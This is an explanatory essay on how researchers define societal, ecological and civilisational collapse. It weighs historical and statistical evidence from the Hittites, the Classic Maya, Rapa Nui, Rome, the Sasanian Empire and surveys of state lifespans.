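# Ecological and Civilisational Collapse: What the Historical and Scientific Evidence Supports

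## What researchers mean by collapse, catastrophe and extinction

Societal collapse is a fairly rapid, lasting and large loss of a society's political organisation and complexity. Complexity here means the number of specialised roles, institutions and levels of organisation. Collapse often, but not always, involves many deaths. The standard examples are the end of the Western Roman Empire in the fifth century and the breakdown of the Classic Maya kingdoms of Central America about four hundred years later. Historians still argue over how well the word fits either case.

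People now study these fallen states partly as a guide to the present. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) states with high confidence that every ecosystem it classes as critical, including the Amazon rainforest and the coral reefs of South East Asia, is on a pathway to collapse. Together with the history of fallen states, that finding raises the worry that today's interconnected global civilisation could also collapse, and that humanity might not survive it.

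Arguing from past collapses to human extinction takes two separate steps. Past collapses were regional, so the first step is to argue for a worldwide one by examining how the modern world resembles or differs from, say, fifth-century Gaul. The second is to explain why nobody would survive a worldwide collapse. Writers easily skip both steps because "collapse" can refer to a bleached reef, a fallen dynasty or an empty planet.

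### Societal and ecological collapse

Most researchers start from Joseph Tainter, an American anthropologist, who in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) equated collapse with the "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". His definition is standard enough that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, a student handout, consists of it and one other quotation from the book. In the fuller passage that Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on 'Collapse'* (2021) reproduces, Tainter explains "established": the society must have been at that level of complexity, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and anything slower or milder is decline. Among the signs of lost complexity, *The risk of climate ruin* lists reduced social stratification, less economic specialisation and a breakdown in central control and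 the rule of law. A nation-state that breaks up into chiefdoms has collapsed, on Tainter's account, and so has a chiefdom that splits into feuding villages. Deaths do not enter into it. (Why societies lose complexity is a separate question, on which Tainter has a theory of diminishing returns.)

Jared Diamond, the geographer whose book *Collapse* (2005) popularised the subject, defines collapse more loosely than Tainter, as a drastic fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for a long time. A region that lost most of its people but kept its institutions would therefore have collapsed by Diamond's definition but not by Tainter's. In RealKM's *Collapse*, Diamond rejects the idea that everyone in a society must die, since that would exclude most of the cases that scholars recognise. He also excludes the American downturn of 2008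 and the fall in Ireland's population during the potato famine of 1846–1851, because he considers them temporary. The Irish example is questionable, because the island still has fewer inhabitants than it had before the famine. Diamond concedes, in the prologue on Barnes & Noble's *Collapse* page, that the line between decline and collapse is arbitrary.

Losing complexity can also be good for a society. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) bases its case against the older definitions on this point. Its best example comes from Tainter, who credits the Byzantine Empire's rejuvenation to a simplification in the seventh century, when it sharply cut its government and fell back on self-sufficient manors. By his own definition, this looks like a collapse. The break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century would count too, though most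 people would celebrate it (Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*). Other researchers define collapse as a rapid loss of "system identity", meaning that a system's main actors, parts and connections disappear, along with much of its capital. This definition has a similar problem, because a quick switch from fossil fuels to renewable energy would eliminate oil companies, pipelines and tanker fleets, and so count as the collapse of the energy system.

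Steel and colleagues define societal collapse as a pervasive, hard-to-reverse loss of a society's collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. A three-day power cut is too brief to qualify, and a failed state does not qualify if local governments, charities or trading networks can still keep people fed and safe. Capacity is judged against the existing population, so farming that used to feed a million people and can now feed only a hundred thousand has collapsed, even though it would have been ample for a smaller society. This definition comes closest to what people fear about the future, but it is hard to apply to the past, because archaeologists can recognise an abandoned palace far more easily than they can establish whether ordinary families starved or moved away. The definition based on lost organisation is easier to apply to historical evidence, with deaths and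 unmet needs established separately. Global collapse is societal collapse across essentially the whole world at about the same time, and there is no historical example of it.

Ecologists use "collapse" for a different kind of event. In the UK government assessment, an ecosystem collapses when it passes a critical threshold beyond which the change may be irreversible and it can no longer maintain its essential structure or function. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes a *Glossary* for its Red List of Ecosystems, which defines collapse as the ecosystem losing its defining features and a different type of ecosystem replacing it. The Amazon, for example, could become a drier savannah. Many of the old species may survive such a change, but in different proportions.

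British officials are slightly inconsistent about whether collapse is permanent. Their formal definition qualifies this with "potentially", but their headline judgement makes the stronger claim that collapse is an irreversible loss of function "beyond repair". On either wording, a forest that turns into savannah puts pressure on the societies that depend on it, but we cannot tell from ecology alone whether those societies will then collapse.

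### How many deaths make a catastrophe

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which calls for research into worst-case warming, offers working definitions for global-scale disasters. It defines "societal collapse" as political fragmentation or state failure together with a relatively rapid, enduring and significant loss of capital and system identity. Such a collapse can lead to mass death, but the definition does not require it.

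Some researchers define worldwide disasters partly by the death toll. A global "decimation" is the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, and a global catastrophe is the loss of 25%. Both definitions also require severe disruption of critical global systems, such as food, and the deaths and disruption must occur within years or decades.

With about 8 billion people alive, the 10% threshold is 800 million deaths and the 25% threshold is 2 billion. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) gives estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population, which is below both thresholds. A loss of 2 billion people would leave 6 billion, about as many as were alive in 1999, so even a disaster well past the 25% threshold would be very far from extinction.

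Kemp and colleagues call the figures partly arbitrary and treat them as rules of thumb. They intend 10% to mark a loss that has a precedent and 25% to mark an unprecedented one. The time window makes the thresholds even less precise. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, which adds up to nearly 2 billion over three decades, so the thresholds make sense only if they count deaths beyond those.

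In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 paper about AI risk, Sienicki and Sienicki describe collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain contemporary global civilisation. They choose not to give a universal number for collapse and instead require assessors to name the functions of concern, measure how much of each has been lost, and specify what would count as restoring them.

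They also treat lost capacity, duration and recoverability as separate matters. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. Two disasters with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one destroyed the knowledge and coordination needed to rebuild. A drawback is that two researchers could agree on every fact about a disaster and disagree on whether it was a collapse. The thresholds in *Climate Endgame* are cruder, but anyone with population figures can apply them.

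Sienicki and Sienicki use "extinction" strictly, to mean that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. Neither worldwide disruption nor the collapse of civilisation implies extinction. Anyone who predicts it must also explain why people scattered across the planet, who vary greatly in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, would all die.

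### Four scales of severity

Much of the disagreement over definitions comes from treating four separate questions as one: how many people die, how much organisation a society loses, how far the damage reaches, and whether it is permanent. A society can suffer badly in one of these ways and little in another. The potato famine, for example, killed a large share of Ireland's people but left British rule in place. The colonial empires lost their whole political structure with no comparable fall in population.

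| Term | Deaths | Lost organisation | Reach | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal collapse (Tainter) | Not required | Rapid, significant loss of complexity | One society, of any size | Not specified |
| Societal collapse (Diamond) | Drastic fall in population, or the loss in the next column | Drastic loss of complexity | A considerable area | An extended time |
| Societal collapse (Steel and colleagues) | No figure, but most people's basic needs go unmet | Loss of collective capacity | Most of a society | Hard to reverse |
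| Global catastrophe (Kemp and colleagues) | 25% of humanity | Severe disruption of critical systems | Worldwide | Not required |
| Civilisational collapse (Sienicki and Sienicki) | No figure | Large loss of capacities | Global civilisation | Persistent, but perhaps recoverable |
| Human extinction | Everyone | Total | Worldwide | Permanent |

### Existential catastrophe

Philosophers have paid most attention to permanence. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). In *The precipice* (2020), he sorts such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia.

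A collapse with survivors can be classed with extinction because most of what extinction would take away lies in the future, namely all the later generations and whatever they might have achieved. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord imagines a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild and remain foragers for ever. Nearly all of that future would be lost in this case too.

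In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains in more detail why extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity must die out some day, so only premature extinction can count. Even then, the definition would miss a nuclear war or pandemic that left a much smaller population living at subsistence level, if advanced technological civilisation never re-emerged. Greaves therefore includes any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction. As she acknowledges, this works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which is far from clear under some theories of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures with different numbers of people.

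According to the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse must be both global and irreversible to qualify as an existential catastrophe. Most collapses would fall far short of that standard, including the fall of Rome, which was neither global nor irreversible.

Irreversibility is hard to apply in practice, because nobody living through a collapse could be certain that it was permanent. Greaves raises this problem for a global dictatorship, and leans towards a definition based on how much expected value an event destroys, which observers could apply at the time. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery will never come. Kemp and colleagues set the usual definition aside for scientific work, arguing that "potential" depends on what people value in the long run. They have a point about potential, but whether farming, states and industry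 would return after a collapse is a factual question that researchers can study without first agreeing on what to value in the long run.

### Which evidence bears on which outcome

Severe disruption, lasting collapse and human extinction are different outcomes, and a formula from Sienicki and Sienicki helps to distinguish them. If p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance that humanity then avoids every existential outcome, the chance of a catastrophe with an existential outcome is p × (1 − Q). Evidence that p is high does not establish the value of Q, which can change the result greatly. With invented figures, if p is 10%, the result is 0.1% when Q is 99% and 5% when Q is 50%.

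Case studies from archaeology and history provide the most direct evidence of lasting collapse, but only on a regional scale. They cannot show that a collapse would end humanity, because people elsewhere carried on. Comparisons of hundreds of past states show how often states ended and at what age. These counts track collapse only loosely, because a state can end with a change of dynasty while farmers work the same fields. Simulations can show that collapse follows from certain assumptions, but how likely it is in the real world depends on whether those assumptions hold.

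Ecological measurements and climate projections bear most directly on severe disruption. To assess collapse, researchers also have to explain how governments, markets and neighbouring countries would respond to failed harvests or lost land. Models of sudden food loss, for instance after a nuclear war, estimate how many people could starve, which can be compared with the 10% and 25% thresholds. The relevant evidence for Q comes from records of past mass death and studies of what survivors would need to live and rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins find it implausible that pollution, soil erosion, deforestation and similar damage would lead directly to full extinction, though they accept that such damage may leave civilisation considerably less resilient.

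Only expert forecasts can give probabilities for all three outcomes, and those probabilities are uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that some of the events are so rare that there is little data, and others have no precedent, so forecasters fall back on subjective judgement. Others involve several interacting dangers, which makes it hard to assign a probability. Ord, talking to Fitch, compares this with ordinary experimental science, where pinning down a one-in-a-hundred chance might take a thousand trials. For existential catastrophes there have been no trials, so forecasters have to reason from whatever indirect evidence they can find.

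## Case studies from archaeology and history

Archaeologists and historians usually study a collapse by first establishing that a society lost much of its organisation, then looking for a possible cause shortly beforehand. Drought has become the favourite candidate because researchers can now date some ancient dry spells to within a few years. Many disputes arise because researchers can seldom date so precisely when a government ended or people left the countryside.

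### How researchers build a case

The most dramatic evidence of collapse is a destruction layer, a band of ash, fallen masonry and smashed goods across a site. Excavators date it by the style of its pottery or by radiocarbon dating, which measures the decay of carbon-14 in seeds, charcoal or bone. The layer shows that the site burned, but not that the fire ended the settlement. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) reports that excavations at Hattusa, the capital of the Hittite Empire in what is now central Turkey, now indicate that the royal administration emptied the city and left before it burned. Historians had long believed that raiders destroyed it.

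To count settlements across a region, survey teams walk the land, date each site mainly by its broken pottery, and compare the number of sites from each period. The dates can be imprecise. The Sasanians ruled Persia from 224 to 651 CE, and *The Climatic Resilience of the Sasanian Empire* (Jacobson, Gascoigne and Fleitmann, 2025) reports that surveys of their territory rarely date a site more narrowly than "Sasanian". Two villages occupied three centuries apart can therefore seem to have existed at the same time, and it is often unclear whether people left a site before, during or after the fall of the empire.

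Written records can be much more exact, and they sometimes mention specific troubles, such as a famine or an invasion. But many of them come from courts and temples. When a court falls, its scribes stop writing, so historians know least about the decades around the collapse. Ordinary people may hardly have noticed the change. Letters from near modern Tehran suggest that life there changed little after the Sasanian dynasty ended.

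Researchers reconstruct past weather from climate proxies, natural materials whose growth or chemistry varied with temperature or rainfall. Junipers in dry country grow narrow rings in dry years. Each layer of a stalagmite preserves oxygen from the water that dripped on it, and in the Maya region a larger share of the heavy isotope oxygen-18 indicates a drier season. Researchers date the stalagmite using its trapped uranium, which decays to thorium at a known rate. White, Collet and colleagues (2025) note in *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present* that tree rings and ice cores can distinguish single years, whereas cave deposits and pollen can often distinguish only decades or centuries.

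A drought and a society's collapse can seem to coincide because neither is precisely dated. One cave in Yucatán, Mexico, holds evidence of eight severe droughts in 150 years, an average of one every 19 years. If archaeologists can date the abandonment of a nearby city only to within ten years either way, the possible dates span about 20 years. Most spans of that length will include a drought, whether or not drought contributed to the abandonment. Errors in the drought dates make a match even more likely.

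Researchers can partly guard against this by comparing several independently dated records. Jacobson and colleagues did so for a dry phase that began in south-west Asia around 480 CE. The phase appears in several cave and lake records dated by different methods, so it could be a mistake only if all of them contained a similar error.

### The Hittites and the Late Bronze Age

Around 1200 BCE several states of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed, including the Hittite Empire and the palace societies of Mycenaean Greece. Researchers have often linked these collapses to a shift towards a cooler, drier climate that lasted about 300 years. Manning and colleagues doubt that such a gradual change could have ended the Hittite state, because farming societies have often adapted to slow drying. Farmers in the region normally aimed to survive one bad harvest, but two or three in a row were much more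 dangerous.

The team therefore looked for runs of very dry years in juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 km west of Hattusa. Twenty-three samples, from around 18 trees, cover the year 1200 BCE, and the ring dates are accurate to within about three years. A modern weather station nearby recorded less than 250 mm of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals, in 6.25% of years, so the team treated the 6.25% of ancient years with the lowest growth values as probable years of serious harvest failure. In 701 years, they found three such years in a row only three times, in 1494–1492, 1198–1196 and 871–869 BCE. Carbon isotopes from four of the trees also point to dry conditions for several decades before about 1192. The team did not try to convert ring widths into rainfall because no junipers grow around Gordion today to calibrate the old ones against.

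The drought of 1198–1196 fits what historians know about the end of the Hittite empire. The last recorded king, Suppiluliuma II, came to the throne around 1207, and an Egyptian inscription of about 1188 or 1177 lists the Hittites among the peoples swept away by the "Sea Peoples". But those dates only place the fall within a span of about 30 years. A 30-year span chosen at random from the tree-ring record would contain one of the three droughts about one time in eight, so coincidence is unlikely but still possible.

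The drought of the 1490s is a bigger problem for any simple explanation, because it was as long and in the same severity category, yet the Hittite kingdom survived it and went on to rival Egypt. Something must have made the state more vulnerable three centuries later. Manning and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including dependence on grain for both food and taxes, the clearing of much of the land around the capital, and growing political rifts. Hattusa was also far from the sea, and nobody could haul enough grain overland to feed it. Ports such as Ugarit, in Syria, may even have held back shipments. The team concludes that the later drought contributed to the collapse but did not cause it alone, and acknowledges that it lacks the evidence to establish direct causation.

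The imperial government and its written records disappeared, but smaller states that kept some Hittite traditions carried on in south-eastern Anatolia and northern Syria. For the wider region, White and colleagues urge caution because the dates for the change in climate, the destruction of towns and their recovery do not closely match. They report that the idea of a Late Bronze Age "climate apocalypse" now has little support among archaeologists.

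### The Classic Maya

Between about 800 and 1000 CE, people left many of the large cities of the southern Maya lowlands, and rulers gradually stopped putting up dated monuments. Some cities in the north grew during the same period even though the north is drier, so an explanation based on drought has to account for this growth as well as the decline in the south.

The most precise rainfall record comes from James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*. They studied a stalagmite that grew about a millimetre a year, fast enough for them to take around 12 samples from each annual layer and pick out the wet season, on which the maize crop depended. They dated the record by counting the layers and anchoring the count with 15 uranium–thorium dates. They therefore know how long each drought lasted almost to the year,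 but the whole sequence could be up to six years too early or too late.

They define an extreme drought as three or more consecutive years in which the wet-season oxygen value was more than one standard deviation drier than average, and they found eight between 871 and 1021 CE. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, while the longest drought in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten. Famines after colonial-era droughts reduced the Maya population of Yucatán by an estimated 20–50%. These losses give some idea of how dangerous the earlier droughts were, though people under Spanish rule may have had fewer ways to cope.

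Two northern cities fared differently during these droughts. At Uxmal, 51 km from the cave, the known inscriptions date only from 895 to 907, and scholars place the end of the political system around 950, soon after the 13-year drought. At Chichén Itzá, 94 km from the cave, the older part of the city declined, but a newer part flourished into the late 900s. James and colleagues suggest that the city's rulers could bring in maize through trade and tribute. The city declined in the eleventh century, possibly during an even longer drought, but some people stayed.

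Six years of uncertainty in the drought dates affects the argument. The last dated monument in the hills around Uxmal is from 910, two years before the start of a drought that the team dates to 912–916. The monument would fall within that drought if the true dates were two years earlier, or within the previous one, dated to 899–905, if they were five years later. We can say that the carving stopped during a few decades marked by drought, but not which drought stopped it, if any did. James and colleagues also suggest that unpredictable rains undermined confidence in the ruling elite, which is plausible, but a stalagmite cannot provide evidence of what people thought of their rulers.

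The record comes from the north and starts in 871, when the upheaval in the south was already under way, so it is much better evidence about Uxmal and Chichén Itzá than about the southern cities whose abandonment made the Maya collapse famous.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the best-known example of a society that supposedly destroyed itself. Polynesians settled this remote Pacific island by about 1250 CE and carved its giant statues. Jared Diamond popularised an account of "ecocide" in which the islanders cut down their forest to support a population that grew to perhaps 15,000. In this account, hunger, war and cannibalism followed, and the population crashed in the 1600s, before the first Europeans arrived in 1722. Eighteenth-century European visitors estimated that 1,500–3,000 people lived there, so the crash would have removed 80–90% of the population.

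Researchers agree that Rapa Nui's forest disappeared and that people had much to do with it, but they disagree about whether the island's population crashed. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tested for a crash using the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris. When a population shrinks sharply, later generations descend from fewer ancestors, and this affects which gene variants people inherit together. From these patterns, the team inferred that the population was smallest around the time of settlement and then grew steadily.

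To check whether their method could have missed a crash, they simulated many possible histories and compared the results with the real genomes. Histories in which only 10–50% of the islanders survived the 1600s did not fit. This is strong evidence against the crash Diamond describes, but it does not exclude a smaller one in which perhaps a quarter of the people died. The method indicates the population's trend, not its size.

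Researchers have also tested whether the island could ever have fed 15,000 people. Islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones kept the soil moist and broken rock added nutrients. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, trained a computer model on gardens they had found on foot and used it to search satellite images of the whole island. They found only 0.76 km² of gardens. An earlier satellite survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1 km², but that figure included some roads and lava flows by mistake. Davis and colleagues calculate that the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people. Allowing for fish and other crops, they estimate an average of about 3,000, which matches the European reports.

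The calculation appears to be wrong by a factor of ten. An area of 0.76 km² is 76 hectares, but the population estimates assume 760. Binghamton University's account of the research gives the area as around 180 acres, or about 73 hectares, so the smaller figure seems to be right. On the same assumptions about yields, 76 hectares would feed about 390 people at most. Europeans met far more people than that, so either the islanders got most of their food from other sources or the satellite survey missed many gardens, including some that modern building has destroyed. The new map does undermine high population estimates that relied on the old one, but the corrected estimate no longer matches the European reports.

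Researchers use the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough guide to how many people were active on the island, but their results conflict. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) identifies declines lasting several generations, which it classes as demographic collapses, and links them to climate and the loss of palms. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) attributes the dips to sampling error and the effects of radiocarbon calibration. None of its fitted models includes a collapse before European contact, though there are too few dates to decide between the models. The genomes shift the overall evidence against a very large decline, but the smaller ones remain possible.

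Balascio, Bradley and colleagues analysed leaf waxes from two wetlands on Easter Island and found that persistent drought set in around the middle of the sixteenth century. In Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?*, the researchers estimate that annual rainfall fell by 600–800 mm and note that the building of ceremonial platforms declined at about the same time. Robert DiNapoli, an anthropologist, told Scientific American that islanders were still building and using platforms when Europeans arrived. Both could be right if building slowed without stopping. If the islanders changed their religion and farming because the rain failed, there is less reason to blame these changes on their misuse of the land.

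The population certainly crashed later. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to an estimated 110. The Rapanui still live on the island, and some of them advised the genome researchers.

### The western Roman Empire

In 476 CE the general Odoacer deposed the emperor in Italy, after decades in which the western government had been losing land, taxes and soldiers. Many modern historians call the change a transformation, because so much of Roman religion, language and law continued under the new kings. Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that this term is too gentle. His evidence is mostly everyday goods. Under the empire, even fairly modest households had well-made pottery and tiled roofs, often from large workshops that sold over long distances. Between the fifth and seventh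 centuries such goods became scarce across much of the West. In Britain, people stopped using coins for everyday purchases, and potters stopped using the wheel. Farm animals, which had grown larger under Roman rule, became smaller again.

Human skeletons, however, suggest that living standards were lower under the Roman Empire than after it. Adult height depends partly on diet and disease in childhood, so researchers use it as a rough measure of living standards. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten, in *The Biological Standard of Living in Europe during the Last Two Millennia* (2005), found that heights stagnated under the empire and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. Monica Giannecchini and Jacopo Moggi-Cecchi (2008) found that people in central Italy were shorter in the Roman period than in the Iron Age or the Middle Ages.

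Peasants could well have eaten better even as their pottery got worse. The smaller population left more land for each family, including pasture for meat and milk. Fewer people lived in crowded towns, where disease spread easily, and a weaker state may have taken less in tax. Height is an imperfect measure, however, because taller migrants from the north could have raised the average. The skeletons are still good evidence that some people later lived better, but those of adults who grew up after the crisis cannot show how many people died in it.

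Whether the Western Roman Empire collapsed depends largely on the definition used. It did by Tainter's standard, because it lost political unity, specialised trades and long-distance commerce. Steel and colleagues define collapse by whether a society can still meet most people's basic needs. By that definition the answer is less clear, and it probably varied between regions such as Britain and Italy. The eastern half of the empire, ruled from Constantinople, lasted until 1453.

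The order of events also rules out the Late Antique Little Ice Age as a cause of the Western Empire's fall. Jacobson and colleagues date this cold period, which followed large volcanic eruptions, to about 536–660 CE, so it began about 60 years after Odoacer's coup. It may have made recovery harder.

### Jared Diamond and his critics

Diamond's *Collapse: How Societies Choose to Fail or Succeed* considers environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners, and how a society responds to its problems. In 2010 the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee published *Questioning Collapse*, a collection of essays by specialists, many of whom believed Diamond had misrepresented the societies they studied.

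The contributors had two main complaints. The first was that complete collapse is rare. Kings and cities disappear, but people usually move, reorganise and carry on. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, for example. They therefore prefer to write about resilience. The second complaint was that saying a society chose to fail can blame people for their own ruin when conquest, slavery or disease did much of the damage. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argued that rats, which came to Rapa Nui with the settlers and ate palm seeds, did much to destroy the forest, and that the population crashed only after Europeans came. Both also co-wrote the 2024 farmland study.

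Diamond answered in *Two Views of Collapse*, a review in *Nature*, that it makes no sense to call a society resilient when everyone in it dies or most of its population vanishes. The Norse settlements in Greenland, which disappeared in the fifteenth century, support his view, since a colony has ended even if its people emigrated rather than died. As for blame, *Collapse* presents past peoples as no more foolish than we are, and often unable to foresee the harm they were doing.

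Much of this argument is about the meaning of "collapse". Tainter's definition does not require a people to become extinct, and it is hard to find a better word for what happened to the southern Maya cities. But the survival of Mayan languages shows that the Maya outlived those cities as a people, and McAnany and Yoffee were right to object to popular accounts that leave the impression they did not.

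On Rapa Nui, the two sides disagree about facts, and each has some of the evidence. Rats probably harmed the forest, but *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* finds that human population growth best explains the decline in palm pollen. This supports Diamond's view that people cleared the land for farming. The genomes support Hunt and Lipo on the more important question of whether the population crashed. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues explain that their results cannot measure ecological damage but do rule out a severe population collapse as its consequence. The islanders' society therefore seems to have survived the loss of the forest.

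### Societies that endured

Historians are drawn to societies that collapsed because they make more interesting subjects than those that survived, and this produces selection bias. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that ten of 100 states hit by severe drought collapse within a decade, as do ten of another 100 states that had no drought. Drought made no difference to the rate of collapse, but a historian who studies only the ten states that fell after drought will find a drought before every collapse. White and colleagues identify this weakness in case studies of climate and conflict, which usually start from an exceptional climatic event or an exceptional outcome.

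The history of the Sasanian Empire does not fit a simple link between drought and decline. Jacobson and colleagues tested earlier claims that climate severely affected the empire's fortunes by comparing nine rainfall and dust records with its history. They identify two periods of growth. During the first, from 309 to 379 CE, moisture was fairly stable. The second, from 498 to 622, overlapped with the driest phase in the empire's history, yet the government reformed its taxes, built irrigation works and conquered territory as far away as Egypt. The empire fell between 622 and 651, when most of the records suggest that conditions were becoming wetter.

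Political and military events explain the end of the Sasanian Empire better than drought does. A Byzantine counter-offensive began in 622. In 628 the king's son seized power and killed him, and plague and civil war followed. Eleven monarchs took the throne in about four years. Arab armies then conquered what was left.

The same dry phase contributed to a serious decline in Himyar, a kingdom in what is now Yemen. Jacobson and colleagues think irrigation may explain part of the difference. Himyar relied on dams and terraces, which lost water to evaporation and took many workers to repair. Many Sasanian farmers used qanats, underground tunnels that carry groundwater downhill and flow almost as well in dry years as in wet ones. The comparison is persuasive, but the team says that gaps in the evidence prevent confident conclusions. The dates in the climate records can be wrong by several decades,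 and most of the records come from the west of the empire. The only detailed record for Lower Mesopotamia, the empire's agricultural heartland, does not show the early dry phase and suggests slightly drier conditions when the empire fell.

People can also survive by changing how they live, as herders did in Dhofar, in southern Oman. McCorriston, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *South Arabia's prehistoric monument landscape shows social resilience to climate change*, analysed 371 stone monuments built over about 7,000 years, during which the region went from fairly wet to extremely dry. The oldest are large platforms, built when there was more rain. Some contain blocks more than 75 cm long, which take at least seven adults to move, and builders had to finish a platform in one go for it to stand up. After an especially dry period began about 2,700 years ago, people built rows of small standing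 stones called triliths. A few people could put up one set, and others could add to the row when they passed by.

McCorriston and colleagues infer that large gatherings became impractical as pasture grew scarce, so scattered families found another way to maintain their ties. They note that only 18 radiocarbon dates from Dhofar support the sequence of monuments. The monuments also cannot show how many people died or moved away, and the team describes the population as declining or more thinly spread. The herders had thousands of years to adapt, compared with three years for the Hittites, and their way of life survived, though perhaps with far fewer people.

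### What the cases can show about causes

These comparisons show that drought alone is not enough to bring down a state. The Hittites survived the drought of the 1490s BCE, Chichén Itzá recovered from droughts that may have ended Uxmal, and the Sasanians expanded during their driest century. States can also fall without a drought, as the Sasanians eventually did.

A more modest claim is that drought helped determine when a particular state fell, or how badly. The Hittite case supports this fairly well, because the drought and the collapse are close in date, and failed harvests could credibly have reduced tax revenue and left the army hungry. For Uxmal the link is plausible, but the city's chronology is still disputed. On Rapa Nui, the huge loss of life before 1722 that has been attributed to deforestation probably never happened. Case studies cannot show how often droughts of a given severity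 lead to collapse, because that would require also counting the states that survived.

Researchers can make the strongest causal arguments where people at the time left detailed records. White and colleagues give the example of Anatolia in the 1590s, where a large rebellion broke out after the Ottoman government requisitioned army supplies from a region already suffering from drought, cold and famine. Historians can connect the weather, the government's decision and the people's response in this case, which no one can yet do for Hattusa or Uxmal. But the Ottoman Empire survived the crisis by more than 300 years, so the case is evidence of severe disruption rather than collapse.

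## Comparisons across hundreds of past states

Case studies leave out most of the states that survived their crises. Since about 2010, several teams have tried to correct this by collecting the start and end dates of dozens or hundreds of past states and analysing them much as an actuary analyses human lifespans. Newer databases also cover events during each crisis, such as civil wars and epidemics.

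### Survival analysis and the hazard rate

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Doctors use it to study patients, and engineers use it to study machine parts. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that something that still exists will end in the next unit of time. If 200 states reach the age of 50 and two end within the following year, the hazard rate at age 50 is 1% a year, regardless of how many states ended earlier.

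In the simplest case, the hazard rate is the same at every age, and the share of states still standing after t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean lifespan and e is about 2.718. The American researcher Samuel Arbesman reported in 2011 that this exponential curve fits the lifespans of about 40 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, with a mean lifespan of about 220 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) gives the number of empires as 41, and *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) gives it as 42.

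A mean lifespan of 220 years implies a hazard rate of 1/220, or about 0.45% a year. An empire's chance of lasting another century is then e^(−100/220), or about 63%. The formula does not include the empire's age, so the chance is the same for an empire founded 20 years ago as for one founded 500 years ago. On this account, very old empires are rare only because the same yearly risk accumulates. About 40% of empires would last two centuries and 10% would last five.

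Arbesman's result conflicts with the common idea that states grow frail with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested that idea on far more cases. They analysed 324 pre-modern states from MOROS, a dataset compiled by Luke Kemp, and then 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of past societies that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both datasets, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off.

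According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100, whereas the risk to a state stops climbing.

A rising hazard rate changes the odds even if the mean lifespan stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rate climbs steadily from zero at a state's founding to 0.76% a year at age 200, then stays there. The mean lifespan is also about 220 years in this case.

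| Present age of the state | Chance of lasting another century, constant risk | Chance of lasting another century, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| Newly founded | 63% | 83% |
| 100 years | 63% | 57% |
| 200 years or more | 63% | 47% |

Evidence on whether states age therefore has to come from the spread of their lifespans, especially the number of states that ended early, rather than from the average lifespan.

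### Whether states really age

Ciliberti repeated Arbesman's analysis with a different list of 168 empires and again found a constant risk. The empires lasted 298 years on average, and half of them lasted at least 210, close to the 207 years that an exponential curve would give. The data did not differ significantly from the curve in a standard statistical test. Ciliberti acknowledges that this does not prove the curve is right, and the test is also rather lenient here because the curve's mean came from the same data.

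The disagreement with Scheffer and colleagues may be due to which short-lived states are included. Ciliberti's shortest entries are Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom in the third century, the First Mexican Empire, the Korean Empire and the Third Reich. The last three arose after 1800, where the MOROS sample stops. Historians are far more likely to overlook a twelve-year empire from the twentieth century BCE than one from the twentieth century CE.

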